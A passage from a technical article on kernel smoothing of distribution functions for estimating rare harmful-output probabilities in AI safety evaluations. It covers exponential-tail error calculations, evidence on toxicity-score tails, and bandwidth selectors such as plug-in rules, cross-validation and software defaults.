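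Other smoothing methods have the same second-order limit. Hanebeck studies Bernstein polynomials, which suit scores between 0 and 1, and the related Szász estimator, which suits scores with no upper bound. *Asymptotic properties of the multivariate Szász-Mirakyan estimator for cumulative distribution functions* (2026) finds that the Szász estimator's error falls at a rate comparable to that of kernel and Bernstein estimators.

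### When the gain is first-order

For one class of distributions, smoothing reduces the leading term itself. Chacón and colleagues identify this class using the Fourier transform, which describes a density as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Smoothing normally weakens all these waves, which biases the estimate. A *superkernel* leaves every wave below a certain frequency unchanged. If the density contains no waves above some frequency, a narrow enough superkernel therefore gives an exactly unbiased estimate.

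The bandwidth then does not have to shrink as the sample grows. For any h up to a fixed limit, the MISE is exactly V/n − hψ/n, so the relative gain, hψ/V, does not depend on the sample size. For one such density, the Jackson–de la Vallée Poussin distribution, the gain is larger in small samples and levels off at 13% with one superkernel and 17% with another as the sample grows.

Severity scores can rarely have a density with no high-frequency waves, and Berg and Politis call this assumption "unreasonably strong". Such a density cannot be zero over any interval, which rules out every score with a lowest or highest possible value, including token counts and anything on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores that take only separate values, such as whole numbers, have no density at all. A logit scale removes the end points, but the transformed density would still have to contain no high frequencies, and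 even the normal density contains them. The assumption cannot be confirmed from the data, because at n = 300 the random error in the estimated size of each wave is around 0.06, enough to hide a small but nonzero value.

A weaker assumption is that the waves shrink at least exponentially with frequency. The normal distribution and several other standard distributions satisfy it. With a suitable infinite-order kernel, the deficiency of the empirical estimate is then of order n/log n, which is nearly a fixed share of the sample. The gain is still second-order, and these kernels also use negative weights.

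### How little the tail counts

These percentages don't measure the gain at a rare threshold, because MISE depends mostly on error in the middle of the distribution. For normal scores, thresholds between the 10th and 90th percentiles account for 84% of the empirical estimate's MISE. Thresholds exceeded by fewer than one output in a thousand account for 0.05%, so making the squared error at all of them ten times as large would raise the MISE by less than half a percent.

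## What smoothing gains at a rare threshold

For an evaluator with a single threshold, the starting point is again Hjort and Walker's expansion for a normal kernel:

MSE ≈ p(1 − p)/n − h f(t)/(n√π) + ¼h⁴f′(t)².

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth for this threshold,

h³ = f(t)/(n√π f′(t)²),

a special case of a formula that Moriyama gives for general kernels. At a rare threshold the density f(t) and its slope f′(t) are both tiny, so the expansion alone doesn't reveal how the gain compares with p. That depends on the shape of the tail.

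### An exponential tail

The simplest case is a tail in which the exceedance probability falls by the same factor for every extra point of severity:

P(X > x) = p e^(−λ(x − t)).

Here λ is the decay rate, and 1/λ is the decay length, the distance over which the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7. If 1% of outputs score above 50 and 0.1% score above 70, for example, the decay length is 8.7 points. Let u = λh be the bandwidth measured in decay lengths. For this tail f(t) = λp and f′(t) = −λ²p, so dividing the expansion by p² gives

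MSE/p² ≈ (1 − u/√π)/(np) + u⁴/4.

The sample size n and the probability p now appear only as their product, the expected count np, so 300 outputs at p = 0.001 give the same relative gain as 3,000 outputs at p = 0.0001.

The expansion holds only for narrow bandwidths, but rare thresholds require wide ones. For an exponential tail, we can calculate the error in two steps without the expansion. This calculation does not come from a published study.

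With a normal kernel, an output's weight equals the probability that its score plus normal noise hZ exceeds the threshold. For a given Z, the share of scores that exceed the threshold after the noise is added is p e^(uZ). Averaging over Z gives p e^(u²/2), so the smoothed estimate is too high on average by a factor of e^(u²/2).

The variance depends on the mean squared weight. The square of a score's weight is the probability that two independent noise terms would each push the score above t. Both do so when the score exceeds t + hM, where M is the larger of two standard normal draws. Averaging p e^(−uM) over M gives a mean squared weight of 2p e^(u²/2)Φ(−u/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

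Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by n gives the variance. After division by p², and without a term of about 1/n that is negligible when p is small,

MSE/p² ≈ 2e^(u²/2)Φ(−u/√2)/(np) + (e^(u²/2) − 1)².

The table gives the bandwidth that minimises this expression at four expected counts. The typical error is the square root of the MSE as a percentage of p, and the last column is the increase in sample size the empirical estimate would need to reach the same MSE.

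| Expected count | Best bandwidth (decay lengths) | Fall in MSE | Average overestimate | Typical error, counting | Typical error, smoothing | Equivalent extra outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 20% | 31% | 316% | 283% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 16% | 14% | 100% | 92% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 11% | 5% | 32% | 30% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 6% | 1% | 10% | 9.7% | 7% |

Smoothing reduces the MSE by the largest percentage when the expected count is small, which is where the reduction is least useful. At an expected count of 0.1, smoothing removes a fifth of the MSE, but the typical error is nearly three times the probability being estimated. At an expected count of 100, the smoothed estimate is good but only slightly better than the unsmoothed one.

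With 300 outputs and a true p of 0.001, the expected count is 0.3 harmful outputs, and the best bandwidth is 0.65 decay lengths, or 5.6 points on the scale in the example. Smoothing at that bandwidth lowers the MSE by 19% and the typical error from 183% of p to 165%. Counting without smoothing would be equally accurate if the evaluator graded 68 more outputs, which would contain 0.07 harmful ones on average. For a typical error of 10% of p, an evaluator needs about 94,000 outputs with smoothing instead of 100,000 without it.

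### Why the gain stays small

Smoothing gains little at a rare threshold because few outputs fall just below it. In the example with 300 outputs, the evaluator expects 0.3 outputs above the threshold and only 1.1 above a point two bandwidths below it. The smoothed estimate thus depends on about one output, which provides little information however it is weighted.

A wider bandwidth takes in more outputs, but past a certain width their fractional counts raise the variance again. For an exponential tail and a normal kernel, the smoothed variance is 2e^(u²/2)Φ(−u/√2) times the empirical variance, where u is the bandwidth in decay lengths. This factor is 1 at zero bandwidth, falls to a minimum of 0.79 at u ≈ 0.87, and rises past 1 again at u ≈ 1.75. Smoothing therefore reduces the variance by at most 21% in this case, and the bias offsets part of that reduction.

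The size of the upward bias depends on how steeply the tail falls. If the density halves every 5 points, outputs 5 points below the threshold are four times as common as outputs 5 points above it, so smoothing adds four times as much to the estimate from the lower outputs as it removes from the upper ones.

Moriyama's large-sample analysis also shows that smoothing does not change the basic difficulty. Even with the best bandwidth, the relative MSE shrinks only in proportion to 1/(np), as it does for counting.

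### How far to trust the expansion

For the exponential tail, the approximate formula gives a best bandwidth of 0.83(np)^(−1/3) decay lengths and a gain of 0.35(np)^(−1/3). The table compares these predictions with the exact error at the same bandwidth.

| Expected count | Bandwidth from the expansion | Predicted fall in MSE | Actual change in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 75% | 2.5 times as large |
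| 1 | 0.83 | 35% | 5% lower |
| 10 | 0.38 | 16% | 10% lower |
| 100 | 0.18 | 8% | 6% lower |

When the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample is ten or more, using the formula's bandwidth reduces accuracy only slightly. When it is one, that bandwidth loses most of the gain available from smoothing, and when it is 0.1, the smoothed estimate is much worse than counting. The error arises because, in the formula, the variance saving grows without limit and the bias grows only as h², whereas the true bias in an exponential tail grows exponentially in h².

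As with MISE, a bandwidth that is too narrow does less harm than one that is too wide. At an expected count of 1, using half the best bandwidth still lowers the MSE by 12%, while using double the best bandwidth raises it by 31%. The figures in the first table also assume that the evaluator knows the decay rate, which in practice they have to estimate from a handful of high scores.

Simulations support the exact figures, at least for well-behaved scores. Berg and Politis drew 1,000 samples from a normal distribution and compared estimators at 1.5 standard deviations below and above the mean, where the tail beyond each point has a probability of 6.7%. Samples of 15 and 30 therefore have about 1 and 2 expected observations in each tail. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation, smoothing lowered the MSE by 17% and 19% in the two tails at n = 15, and by 15% and 16% at n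 = 30. The exponential calculation gives reductions of 16% at n = 15 and 15% at n = 30.

At p = 0.001, the normal tail also behaves much like an exponential tail. With 300 normal scores, the exact reduction in MSE is 20% at the best bandwidth (0.21 standard deviations), compared with 19% for the exponential tail.

### Underestimates and overestimates

Squared error penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate that is off by the same factor. If p is the true value, a tenfold overestimate has a squared error of 81p², a hundred times the 0.81p² of a tenfold underestimate. For a safety test, the underestimate could be the worse error.

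Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses with an adjustable penalty for underestimation. The family includes squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss. The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, and it penalises a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they add a small shift to keep it finite.

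In their experiments on small transformers, the ranking of estimators depended on the choice of loss. Their method, which had less bias, usually did better when the loss penalized overestimation and underestimation about equally. A rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when the loss penalized underestimation heavily. They conclude that an estimator that errs upward may be preferable for a conservative audit of catastrophic risks. Neither method uses kernel smoothing, but the argument applies to any estimator with an upward bias.

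Smoothing usually underestimates p even though its bias is upward, so the bias doesn't provide a safety margin. At an expected count of 0.1 and the best bandwidth, the smoothed estimate averages 31% above p but falls below p in about three quarters of samples. A few large overestimates account for most of the bias. Counting falls below p more often, in 90% of samples, because it gives zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output.

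A loss based on ratios could also show a larger benefit than the table does, because smoothing replaces estimates of zero with positive ones. That benefit is real only if some outputs score close enough to the threshold to lift the estimate well above zero.

### Other tail shapes

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, describes an upper tail by a shape parameter ξ. An exponential tail has ξ = 0. Positive values mean a heavier tail, one that falls like a power of the score, and negative values mean a tail that ends at a finite score. If the tail follows the theory's standard form, the generalized Pareto distribution, then f′(t) = −(1 + ξ)f(t)²/p. For narrow bandwidths the relative bias is therefore

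½(1 + ξ)u²,

with u now defined as h f(t)/p. The shape changes the bias but leaves the first-order saving in variance as it was.

| Shape near the threshold | ξ | Bias relative to an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat density | −1 | none |
| Density falling in a straight line to zero | −0.5 | half |
| Exponential | 0 | the same |
| Heavy tail, probability falling as 1/x² | 0.5 | one and a half times |

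Where the density is flat around the threshold, smoothing adds no bias, so the evaluator can widen the bandwidth until the kernel reaches the end of the flat stretch. If the density is flat for several bandwidths below the threshold and ends two bandwidths above it, smoothing lowers the variance by about 27% with almost no bias, regardless of the expected count. A density can also have zero slope at a single point, such as the bottom of a dip between two humps. Shao and Xiang (1997), in *Some extensions of the asymptotics of a kernel estimator*, prove that under certain smoothness conditions smoothing can still beat the empirical estimate at such points, and even at points where the density is infinite.

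Heavy tails make the bias larger and the expansion harder to use. Moriyama considers thresholds that move further into the tail as the sample grows, and requires the best bandwidth to shrink to zero. For tails that fall roughly exponentially, it always does. But in six of nine examples from the Burr family, which has power-law tails, the best bandwidth grows without limit, so the expansion does not apply. A log scale avoids this problem because it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one.

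A model may produce most of its harmful outputs in a distinct way, with scores well above the threshold and few in between. These outputs get a weight of almost 1 under either method, so smoothing cannot reduce the variance they cause. If half of the harmful outputs belong to such a group and the other half to an exponential tail, smoothing can reduce the MSE by at most 9% at an expected count of 1, instead of 16%.

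Smoothing can also make the estimate too low on average, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. This happens when the threshold lies on the lower slope of such a group. The density is rising there, so a narrow kernel moves more probability from above the threshold to below it than in the other direction.

### Kernels that correct the bias

Because bias limits the bandwidth, a kernel with less bias might be expected to gain more, and in Berg and Politis's simulation it did. At n = 15, their trapezoid kernel, an infinite-order kernel that takes negative values, lowered the MSE by 34% in both tails, roughly twice the gain from the normal kernel. At n = 30, it lowered the MSE by 24% in one tail and 29% in the other. But the scores were normally distributed, which suits infinite-order kernels particularly well.

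For an exponential tail the advantage depends on the expected count. The fourth-order version of the normal kernel gives an average estimate of p e^(u²/2)(1 − u²/2). Working out its variance in the same way as before gives these results:

| Expected count | Fall in MSE, normal kernel | Fall in MSE, fourth-order kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 6% | 10% |

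The correction helps only when the sample contains several harmful outputs. It also biases the estimate downward, because e^(u²/2)(1 − u²/2) is always below 1. At an expected count of 1 the average estimate is 9% too low, and at 0.1 it is 22% too low. An evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a rare risk would do better with the ordinary kernel, which also avoids the negative estimates that the correction can produce.

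If the tail is known to be exponential, dividing the smoothed estimate by e^(u²/2) is a more direct correction. At a bandwidth of one decay length and with a known decay rate, this removes all the bias and 71% of the variance. Most of that improvement comes from assuming an exponential tail, so the method is a form of tail extrapolation.

### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have applied kernel smoothing of a distribution function to harmful-output scores from language models. In the closest work, Angell and colleagues estimate rare harm probabilities from yes/no labels, and other researchers fit curves to the highest scores. The case for smoothing in this setting therefore rests on general statistical theory and simulations with invented distributions.

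The curve-fitting studies do provide evidence about the shape of real tails. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) gave 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset to each of four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Detoxify, a classifier that returns a toxicity probability, scored one completion per prompt. After a logit transformation, the scores above the 99th percentile fitted a generalized Pareto distribution for all four models, with ξ between −0.004 and −0.18. By the bias formula above, smoothing these scores would produce between 82% and nearly 100% of the bias it would produce for an exponential tail, so the exponential table should be a fair guide.

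This match covers roughly the part of the distribution that the smoothed estimate depends on. At p = 0.001 and n = 300, nearly all the weight in the estimate comes from scores less than three bandwidths below the threshold, which make up the top 0.7% of outputs. The fit is less secure further down, since the 99th percentile was the only cut-off Zhou tested at which a goodness-of-fit test passed for all four models.

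The estimates of ξ are also imprecise. Each is based on about 300 scores, and the 95% intervals for the four models together span −0.27 to 0.11. An evaluator with 300 outputs has only three above the 99th percentile, too few to check the tail's shape.

On the original scale from 0 to 1, the same scores would be much less suitable for smoothing. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, 14% of the completions above the 99th percentile scored over 0.9, and 9% scored over 0.95. The density therefore rises towards the top of the scale, and a threshold of 0.9 would be on the rising side of a bump. One of Zhou's examples shows why the scores bunch. Detoxify gave a fictional threat of murder and a sports fan's swearing almost the same score, above 0.995. The logit scale spreads such scores out, but it doesn't make the classifier any better at distinguishing between the texts.

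When Zhou instead scored the same completions by how improbable their wording was under another language model, the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the scores for any model at any cut-off tested.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. It studies forecasts that extend a straight line through the highest scores on a logarithmic plot, which works if the tail is exponential. Using real chatbot conversations from WildChat, the paper examines the hazard rate of four scores, including reply length and Detoxify toxicity. The hazard rate is the density at a score divided by the probability of exceeding it. It is constant for an exponential tail, but it rose near the top of the range for all four scores. A rising hazard rate means a lighter tail than the exponential, and so less upward bias from smoothing.

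The straight-line forecast can also be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a line through the top scores of 250 prompts gave a probability 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest among 2,050 others. The direction of the error can depend on the sample size. With the smallest model they fine-tuned, forecasts of this score from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, and forecasts from 25,000 prompts were too high.

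Such errors affect smoothing less than they affect extrapolation, because smoothing relies on the shape of the tail only within a few bandwidths of the threshold. But if a rare kind of prompt triggers severe replies and never appears in the sample, smoothing, extrapolation and counting all miss those replies.

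## Automatic bandwidth selectors and how they perform

A bandwidth selector is a rule that computes the bandwidth from the scores. The selectors in this section are all meant to give a low error over the whole distribution, measured by MISE or a weighted version of it. An evaluator interested in a single rare threshold will still encounter them, because they are the selectors that statistical software offers. The most common mistake is to use a bandwidth designed for estimating a density instead.

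### Why density bandwidths smooth too much

A density estimate with a narrow kernel is ragged, and it takes a fairly wide kernel to smooth it. The distribution function is the area under that curve, and adding up area averages out most of the raggedness, so a narrower kernel is enough. For normal scores with standard deviation s, the two rules are

density: 1.06 s n^(−1/5)

distribution: 1.59 s n^(−1/3).

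The distribution rule and the density rule give the same bandwidth at about 21 scores. The distribution rule's bandwidth is 0.70 times as wide as the density rule's at n = 300 and 0.44 times as wide at n = 10,000.

This mistake is easy to make in MATLAB. Its smoothing function, *ksdensity*, can return the probability above a value directly, but the default bandwidth is the best one for estimating normal densities. In an example with hospital patients' weights, MathWorks' *ksdensity* page says the default seems to smooth the distribution function too much, then reduces the bandwidth from 0.107 to 0.05.

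At a rare threshold, the density rule biases the estimate more than a plot of the whole curve would suggest. Suppose 200 scores are normally distributed and p = 0.001. The density rule gives a bandwidth of 0.37 standard deviations and an estimate that is 86% too high on average. The distribution rule gives 0.27 standard deviations and an estimate 43% too high. The expected count is only 0.2, so variance still accounts for most of the error, and even the density rule has an MSE about 7% lower than counting. The distribution rule's MSE is 19% lower. With 100,000 scores, bias matters more, and the density rule's MSE is 20% higher than that of counting, while the distribution rule's is still about 6% lower.

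In 2000, Hjort and Walker wrote the proof, mentioned earlier, that density bandwidths oversmooth in large samples; they posted it online only in 2026. They compared the smoothed distribution function with the empirical one and multiplied the gap by √n, which keeps the width of a confidence band constant as the sample grows. With a normal kernel, the average gap at a score x is then about

½√n h² f′(x).

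If h shrinks as n^(−1/5), the smoothing bias multiplied by √n grows as n^(1/10), so wherever the density has a slope, the smoothed curve eventually leaves any band of fixed width on that scale. If h shrinks as n^(−1/4), the scaled bias stays constant, and if h shrinks as n^(−1/3), it goes to zero.

Hjort and Walker describe the convergence as "quite slow". For normal scores, the gap is widest one standard deviation from the mean, where the density is steepest. With the density rule, it reaches the edge of the usual 95% band for the whole curve only at a sample size of about ten billion. The theorem is a good reason to distrust density bandwidths in principle, but the reason that matters to an evaluator is the extra error at ordinary sample sizes.

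The same is true of the cap they propose, which is the largest h that keeps the smoothed curve inside the confidence band everywhere. They suggest perhaps choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation below that limit. Their quick version of the cap for normal scores and a 95% band is 3.35 s n^(−1/4). At n = 200 that is 0.89 standard deviations, more than twice the density rule's bandwidth, and smoothing that much would make the average estimate at p = 0.001 about ten times too high. The cap limits gross oversmoothing of the whole curve but does not prevent oversmoothing in the tail.

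### The normal reference rule

The simplest selector assumes the scores are normally distributed and sets h = 1.59 s n^(−1/3), where s is their standard deviation. Bowman, Hall and Prvan (1998), in *Bandwidth selection for the smoothing of distribution functions*, compared several selectors by simulation and found a simple reference bandwidth "quite effective". Such a bandwidth can still fail badly when a few extreme scores inflate s.

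A common fix is to replace s with either the standard deviation or the interquartile range divided by 1.349, whichever is smaller. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores, and dividing it by 1.349 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez (2012), in *Nonparametric Kernel Distribution Function Estimation with kerdiest*, recommend this measure of spread for the selectors in their software.

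The interquartile version of the rule does much better than the plain rule on the "outlier" shape from the standard set of test distributions, in which nine tenths of the scores form a spike one tenth as wide as the spread of the rest. At n = 120, the plain rule gives a bandwidth slightly wider than the spike, and the MISE of the smoothed estimate, by Oryshchenko's exact formula, is 2.6 times that of the empirical estimate. The interquartile version gives a bandwidth a third as wide as the plain rule's, which lowers this ratio to 0.90. When only a third of the scores are in the spike, it lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.04, which is still slightly worse than the empirical estimate.

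In Oryshchenko's own calculations, which assume the true spread is known, the repaired rule does surprisingly well on the outlier shape and on several shapes with two or three humps. It can do extremely poorly on strongly skewed distributions and ones with many narrow peaks, even with a million observations. This is a concern for severity scores, which are often strongly skewed.

Refusals can also break the repaired rule. If more than three quarters of the outputs score exactly zero and the evaluator hasn't split them off first, the interquartile range is zero and so is the bandwidth.

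### Plug-in selectors

The bandwidth that minimizes MISE, (ψ/R)^(1/3) n^(−1/3), contains one unknown, the roughness R = ∫f′(x)²dx. A plug-in selector estimates R from the scores and inserts the estimate into the formula. Estimating R requires a preliminary bandwidth, called a pilot, because the evaluator must smooth the scores to estimate the density's slope f′.

Altman and Léger (1995), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel distribution function estimation*, proposed an early version. As Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez set it out, the procedure has three steps:

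1. Take a pilot bandwidth of n^(−0.3) times the spread of the scores.
2. With that pilot, estimate the density and its slope at every observed score. Average the densities to get an estimate of ∫f², and average the squared slopes to get an estimate of ∫f′²f.
3. Set h = (ψ∫f² / ∫f′²f)^(1/3) n^(−1/3), using the two estimates and a kernel of variance one.

In Altman and Léger's simulations, this rule gave a good estimate of the theoretically best bandwidth from as few as ten observations. But because of the extra f in each integral, it minimizes an error that weights each threshold by how many scores lie near it. Hansen objects that this gives the tails too little weight and can oversmooth them. For normal scores the weighted target is 1.73 s n^(−1/3) instead of 1.59 s n^(−1/3). The difference is modest, but a larger bandwidth is the wrong direction for an evaluator interested in the upper tail.

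The selectors of Polansky and Baker (2000) and Hansen (2004) estimate the unweighted R. Both use a plug-in rule for the pilot bandwidth as well. The best pilot bandwidth for estimating R depends on the roughness of the next derivative of the density, the best one for estimating that roughness depends on the derivative after it, and so on. The evaluator stops the chain after a few stages by treating the scores as normally distributed.

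Write R_m for the integral of the squared m-th derivative of the density, so that R₁ is the roughness R in the formula. Hansen's rule with four stages and a normal kernel runs as follows:

1. Compute R₅ as if the scores were normal, which gives 8.33/s¹¹.
2. Starting with m = 4, compute the pilot bandwidth a = [2^(m+1/2) Γ(m + ½) / (π n R_(m+1))]^(1/(2m+3)), where Γ is the gamma function.
3. For every pair of scores, evaluate the derivative of order 2m of a normal density with standard deviation a at the difference between them. Average over all n² pairs, including each score with itself, and multiply by (−1)^m. The result is the estimate of R_m.
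4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m = 3, 2 and 1.
5. Set h = (ψ/R₁)^(1/3) n^(−1/3), with ψ = 0.564.

The table follows the calculation for 300 normal scores with standard deviation one, supposing that each estimate comes out at its true value.

| Stage | Pilot bandwidth | Roughness estimated |
|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0.73 | R₄ = 1.85 |
| m = 3 | 0.65 | R₃ = 0.53 |
| m = 2 | 0.55 | R₂ = 0.21 |
| m = 1 | 0.42 | R₁ = 0.14 |
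| Final bandwidth | 0.24 | |

Estimating in stages makes the bandwidth depend less on the assumption that the scores are normal. In the reference rule, a tenfold error in R changes the bandwidth by a factor of 2.2. In the four-stage rule, a tenfold error in R₅ changes the first pilot bandwidth by a factor of 1.23 and the final bandwidth by even less. However, high-order derivatives are hard to estimate, so adding stages eventually stops helping.

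Polansky and Baker's procedure uses the same chain of formulas, but its starting point uses the interquartile measure of spread, and it usually has a different number of stages. Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez consider two stages sufficient for most applications.

### Hansen's simulation

Hansen tested the reference rule, with the plain standard deviation, against plug-in rules of one to eight stages. The test distributions were nine normal mixtures scaled to the same variance, with 10,000 samples at each of four sample sizes from 10 to 120. The results table covers eight of the nine. Each entry below is the MISE at n = 120 divided by that of the empirical estimate, so a value above 1 means smoothing increased the error.

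| Shape | Reference rule | Two stages | Four stages | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mildly skewed | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Spike on a broad base | 1.59 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Outlier | 3.38 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Two overlapping humps | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two separate humps | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
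| Two unequal humps | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The reference rule comes within a point of the best selector for five of the eight shapes. At n = 10 with normal scores it is the best, with a ratio of 0.69 against 0.72 for four stages. For the other three shapes it does substantial harm, which grows with the sample size. For the outlier shape, the ratio rises from 2.21 at n = 10 to 3.38 at n = 120. Using four stages removes nearly all of that risk and performs almost as well on the other five shapes.

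Hansen concludes that the four-stage rule beats the empirical estimate for every distribution and sample size tested, but the published figures show it doing slightly worse for the spike on a broad base. Its ratio there is 1.01 at both n = 30 and n = 60, compared with 1.07 and 1.10 for the two-stage rule.

Two features of the results matter for severity scores. First, for the strongly skewed shape, the reference rule is slightly better than the four-stage rule at n = 120. This fits Hansen's finding that the formula behind every plug-in rule gives too narrow a bandwidth for this shape, so estimating R more accurately doesn't help. Second, Hansen computed the errors on a grid that stopped 2.5 standard deviations either side of zero, which leaves out the far tail.

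### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates the error at each of many candidate bandwidths from the data and picks the bandwidth with the lowest estimate. Sarda proposed a version for distribution functions in 1993. It leaves out each score in turn, smooths the others, and compares the smoothed curve at the missing score with the empirical distribution function:

Σ [Fₙ(Xᵢ) − F̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)]².

Here Fₙ is the empirical distribution function of the whole sample and F̂₋ᵢ is the smoothed estimate without score i. An unsmoothed curve always matches Fₙ best, so the criterion favors not smoothing. Leaving out a score prevents this in density estimation, but Altman and Léger showed that for distribution functions it makes no difference in large samples, since one score hardly changes the curve. They found that the criterion tends to rise with the bandwidth, so that with a hundred or so scores it will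 always select the smallest bandwidth available. This contradicted Sarda's theorem that the method was optimal, and in simulations the method failed even at n = 1,000.

Bowman and colleagues replaced the target. Their criterion is

CV(h) = (1/n) Σ ∫ [1(Xᵢ ≤ x) − F̂₋ᵢ(x)]² dx,

where 1(Xᵢ ≤ x) is a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the missing score. On average over repeated samples the step equals F(x), and it is independent of the curve fitted to the other scores. The expected value of the criterion therefore splits into two parts,

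∫F(x)(1 − F(x))dx + MISE(h),

with the MISE for a sample of n − 1. The first part does not depend on h, so minimizing the criterion minimizes an unbiased estimate of the MISE. Bowman and colleagues proved that the chosen bandwidth is good enough in large samples to secure the second-order gain, a stronger result than the usual one that the total error approaches its minimum.

Smoothing lowers the criterion only slightly. For 300 normal scores, its expected value is about 0.566, and the best bandwidth lowers this by 0.0003 compared with no smoothing. Much of the random variation is the same at every bandwidth and cancels when bandwidths are compared, but the curve of the criterion against bandwidth can still have several local minima. Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez note that false minima are more likely at bandwidths that are too small, and advise looking at the whole curve.

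The default grid of candidate bandwidths may also be too coarse. Their program tries 50 bandwidths, from 1/200 of the range of the scores to half of it. If these are evenly spaced, they are about 0.06 standard deviations apart for 300 normal scores, which is a large step when the best bandwidth is 0.22. One extreme score widens the range and increases the spacing, so an evaluator should supply a grid that is finer at the low end.

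The advantage of cross-validation over the formulas is that it can reveal when scores are not really continuous. On a five-level scale, it will usually select the smallest bandwidth available, which correctly indicates that smoothing will not help, whereas the reference rule would return an ordinary-looking bandwidth.

*Indirect Maximum Entropy Bandwidth* (Oryshchenko, 2016) also leaves out each score in turn and computes its position, between 0 and 1, in the smoothed distribution of the others. If the smoothed distribution is right, these positions are spread evenly. The paper compares several measures of evenness and recommends the bandwidth that minimizes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which gives extra weight to positions near 0 and 1. This weighting is attractive for estimating tail probabilities, but the recommendation is based on reliability across distribution shapes, not accuracy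 at rare thresholds.

### Fitting a mixture first

The plug-in rules above rely on an approximation to MISE that can be poor in small samples. Oryshchenko's mixture plug-in avoids this approximation. The evaluator fits a mixture of normal curves to the scores, treats the fitted mixture as the true distribution, and searches for the bandwidth that minimizes its exact MISE. To choose the number of curves, Oryshchenko tried the standard criteria AIC and BIC, which both penalize extra parameters (BIC more heavily). Each fit was run from ten random starting points because the fitting algorithm can stop at a local optimum.

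The comparison with cross-validation used fifteen normal mixtures, a gamma distribution and two heavy-tailed Student t distributions, with 10,000 samples of each size. Both methods use the ordinary normal kernel, and the mixture method uses BIC. The table gives the reduction in MISE relative to counting for some of these distributions, with negative numbers for increases.

| Shape | Cross-validation, n = 50 | Mixture, n = 50 | Cross-validation, n = 400 | Mixture, n = 400 |
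|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.8% | 22.0% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| Strongly skewed | 5.2% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Spike on a broad base | 3.0% | −0.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Broad hump with five narrow spikes | 16.3% | 17.1% | −3.7% | −2.1% |
| Gamma | 15.4% | 15.3% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 14.2% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the differences are under one percentage point because the MISE is nearly flat around its minimum. For 300 normal scores, a bandwidth 20% too wide or too narrow reduces the 15% gain by about one percentage point. Selectors can therefore give noticeably different values of h and still produce almost equally accurate curves.

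Cross-validation was the best method for only one of the fifteen mixtures. But those distributions favor a method that fits normal mixtures, and cross-validation was clearly the best for the heavy-tailed distributions at small sample sizes. Overall, Oryshchenko prefers the mixture method with BIC and the ordinary kernel, but notes that no method is best everywhere.

The mixture method can also choose a higher-order kernel, which helped a good deal when the scores were normally distributed. But with 400 scores from the hump with five spikes, that version's MISE was 13% higher than that of counting. The fit can also fail if a judge gives many outputs exactly the same score, because one of the fitted curves can shrink onto that value.

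### A default for the whole curve

A reasonable default is Polansky and Baker's plug-in with four stages, computed after removing any lump of refusals and putting skewed scores on a logit or log scale. It combines the number of stages that Hansen recommends with a starting point that extreme scores cannot distort, and it needs no grid or fitting algorithm. No simulation described here compared this exact rule with cross-validation on the same samples, but results for closely related rules look similar. Hansen's four-stage rule lowered MISE at n = 120 by 16% for normal scores, 6% for the strongly skewed shape and 9% for the outlier shape. In Oryshchenko's study at n = 100, cross-validation lowered it by 17%, 4% and 8%, respectively.

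Cross-validation is a good check on the plug-in bandwidth. If it gives a bandwidth less than half as wide, the scores may be too coarse or have a narrow peak that the plug-in missed, and the evaluator should plot them before going on.

The R package kerdiest, updated in June 2025, includes the Altman–Léger and Polansky–Baker plug-ins and Bowman and colleagues' cross-validation (Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez, 2025). Its function PBbw uses two stages by default, so the evaluator has to request four. The R package ks needs less setup. Its function kcde uses a plug-in selector made for distribution functions unless the user supplies a bandwidth, and it returns exceedance probabilities when tail.flag is set to "upper.tail" (R Documentation, *kcde*). The selector allows at most two stages.

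The R function described in *np.distribution.bw* provides a normal reference rule and least-squares cross-validation for distribution functions. *Bandwidth selection in kernel distribution function estimation* (Lopez-de-Ullibarri, 2015) presents kcdf, a Stata command with both plug-in and cross-validation selectors.

Python users need to be more careful with default bandwidths. The default in SciPy's *Kernel density estimation* guide is Scott's rule, which is meant for densities and gives a bandwidth that shrinks as n^(−1/5). The statsmodels library has a method for distribution functions, but it defaults to a normal reference rule, and the bandwidths in its two-variable example match the density version of that rule. The safe option in either library is to compute h separately and apply the weights directly, which takes one line of code.

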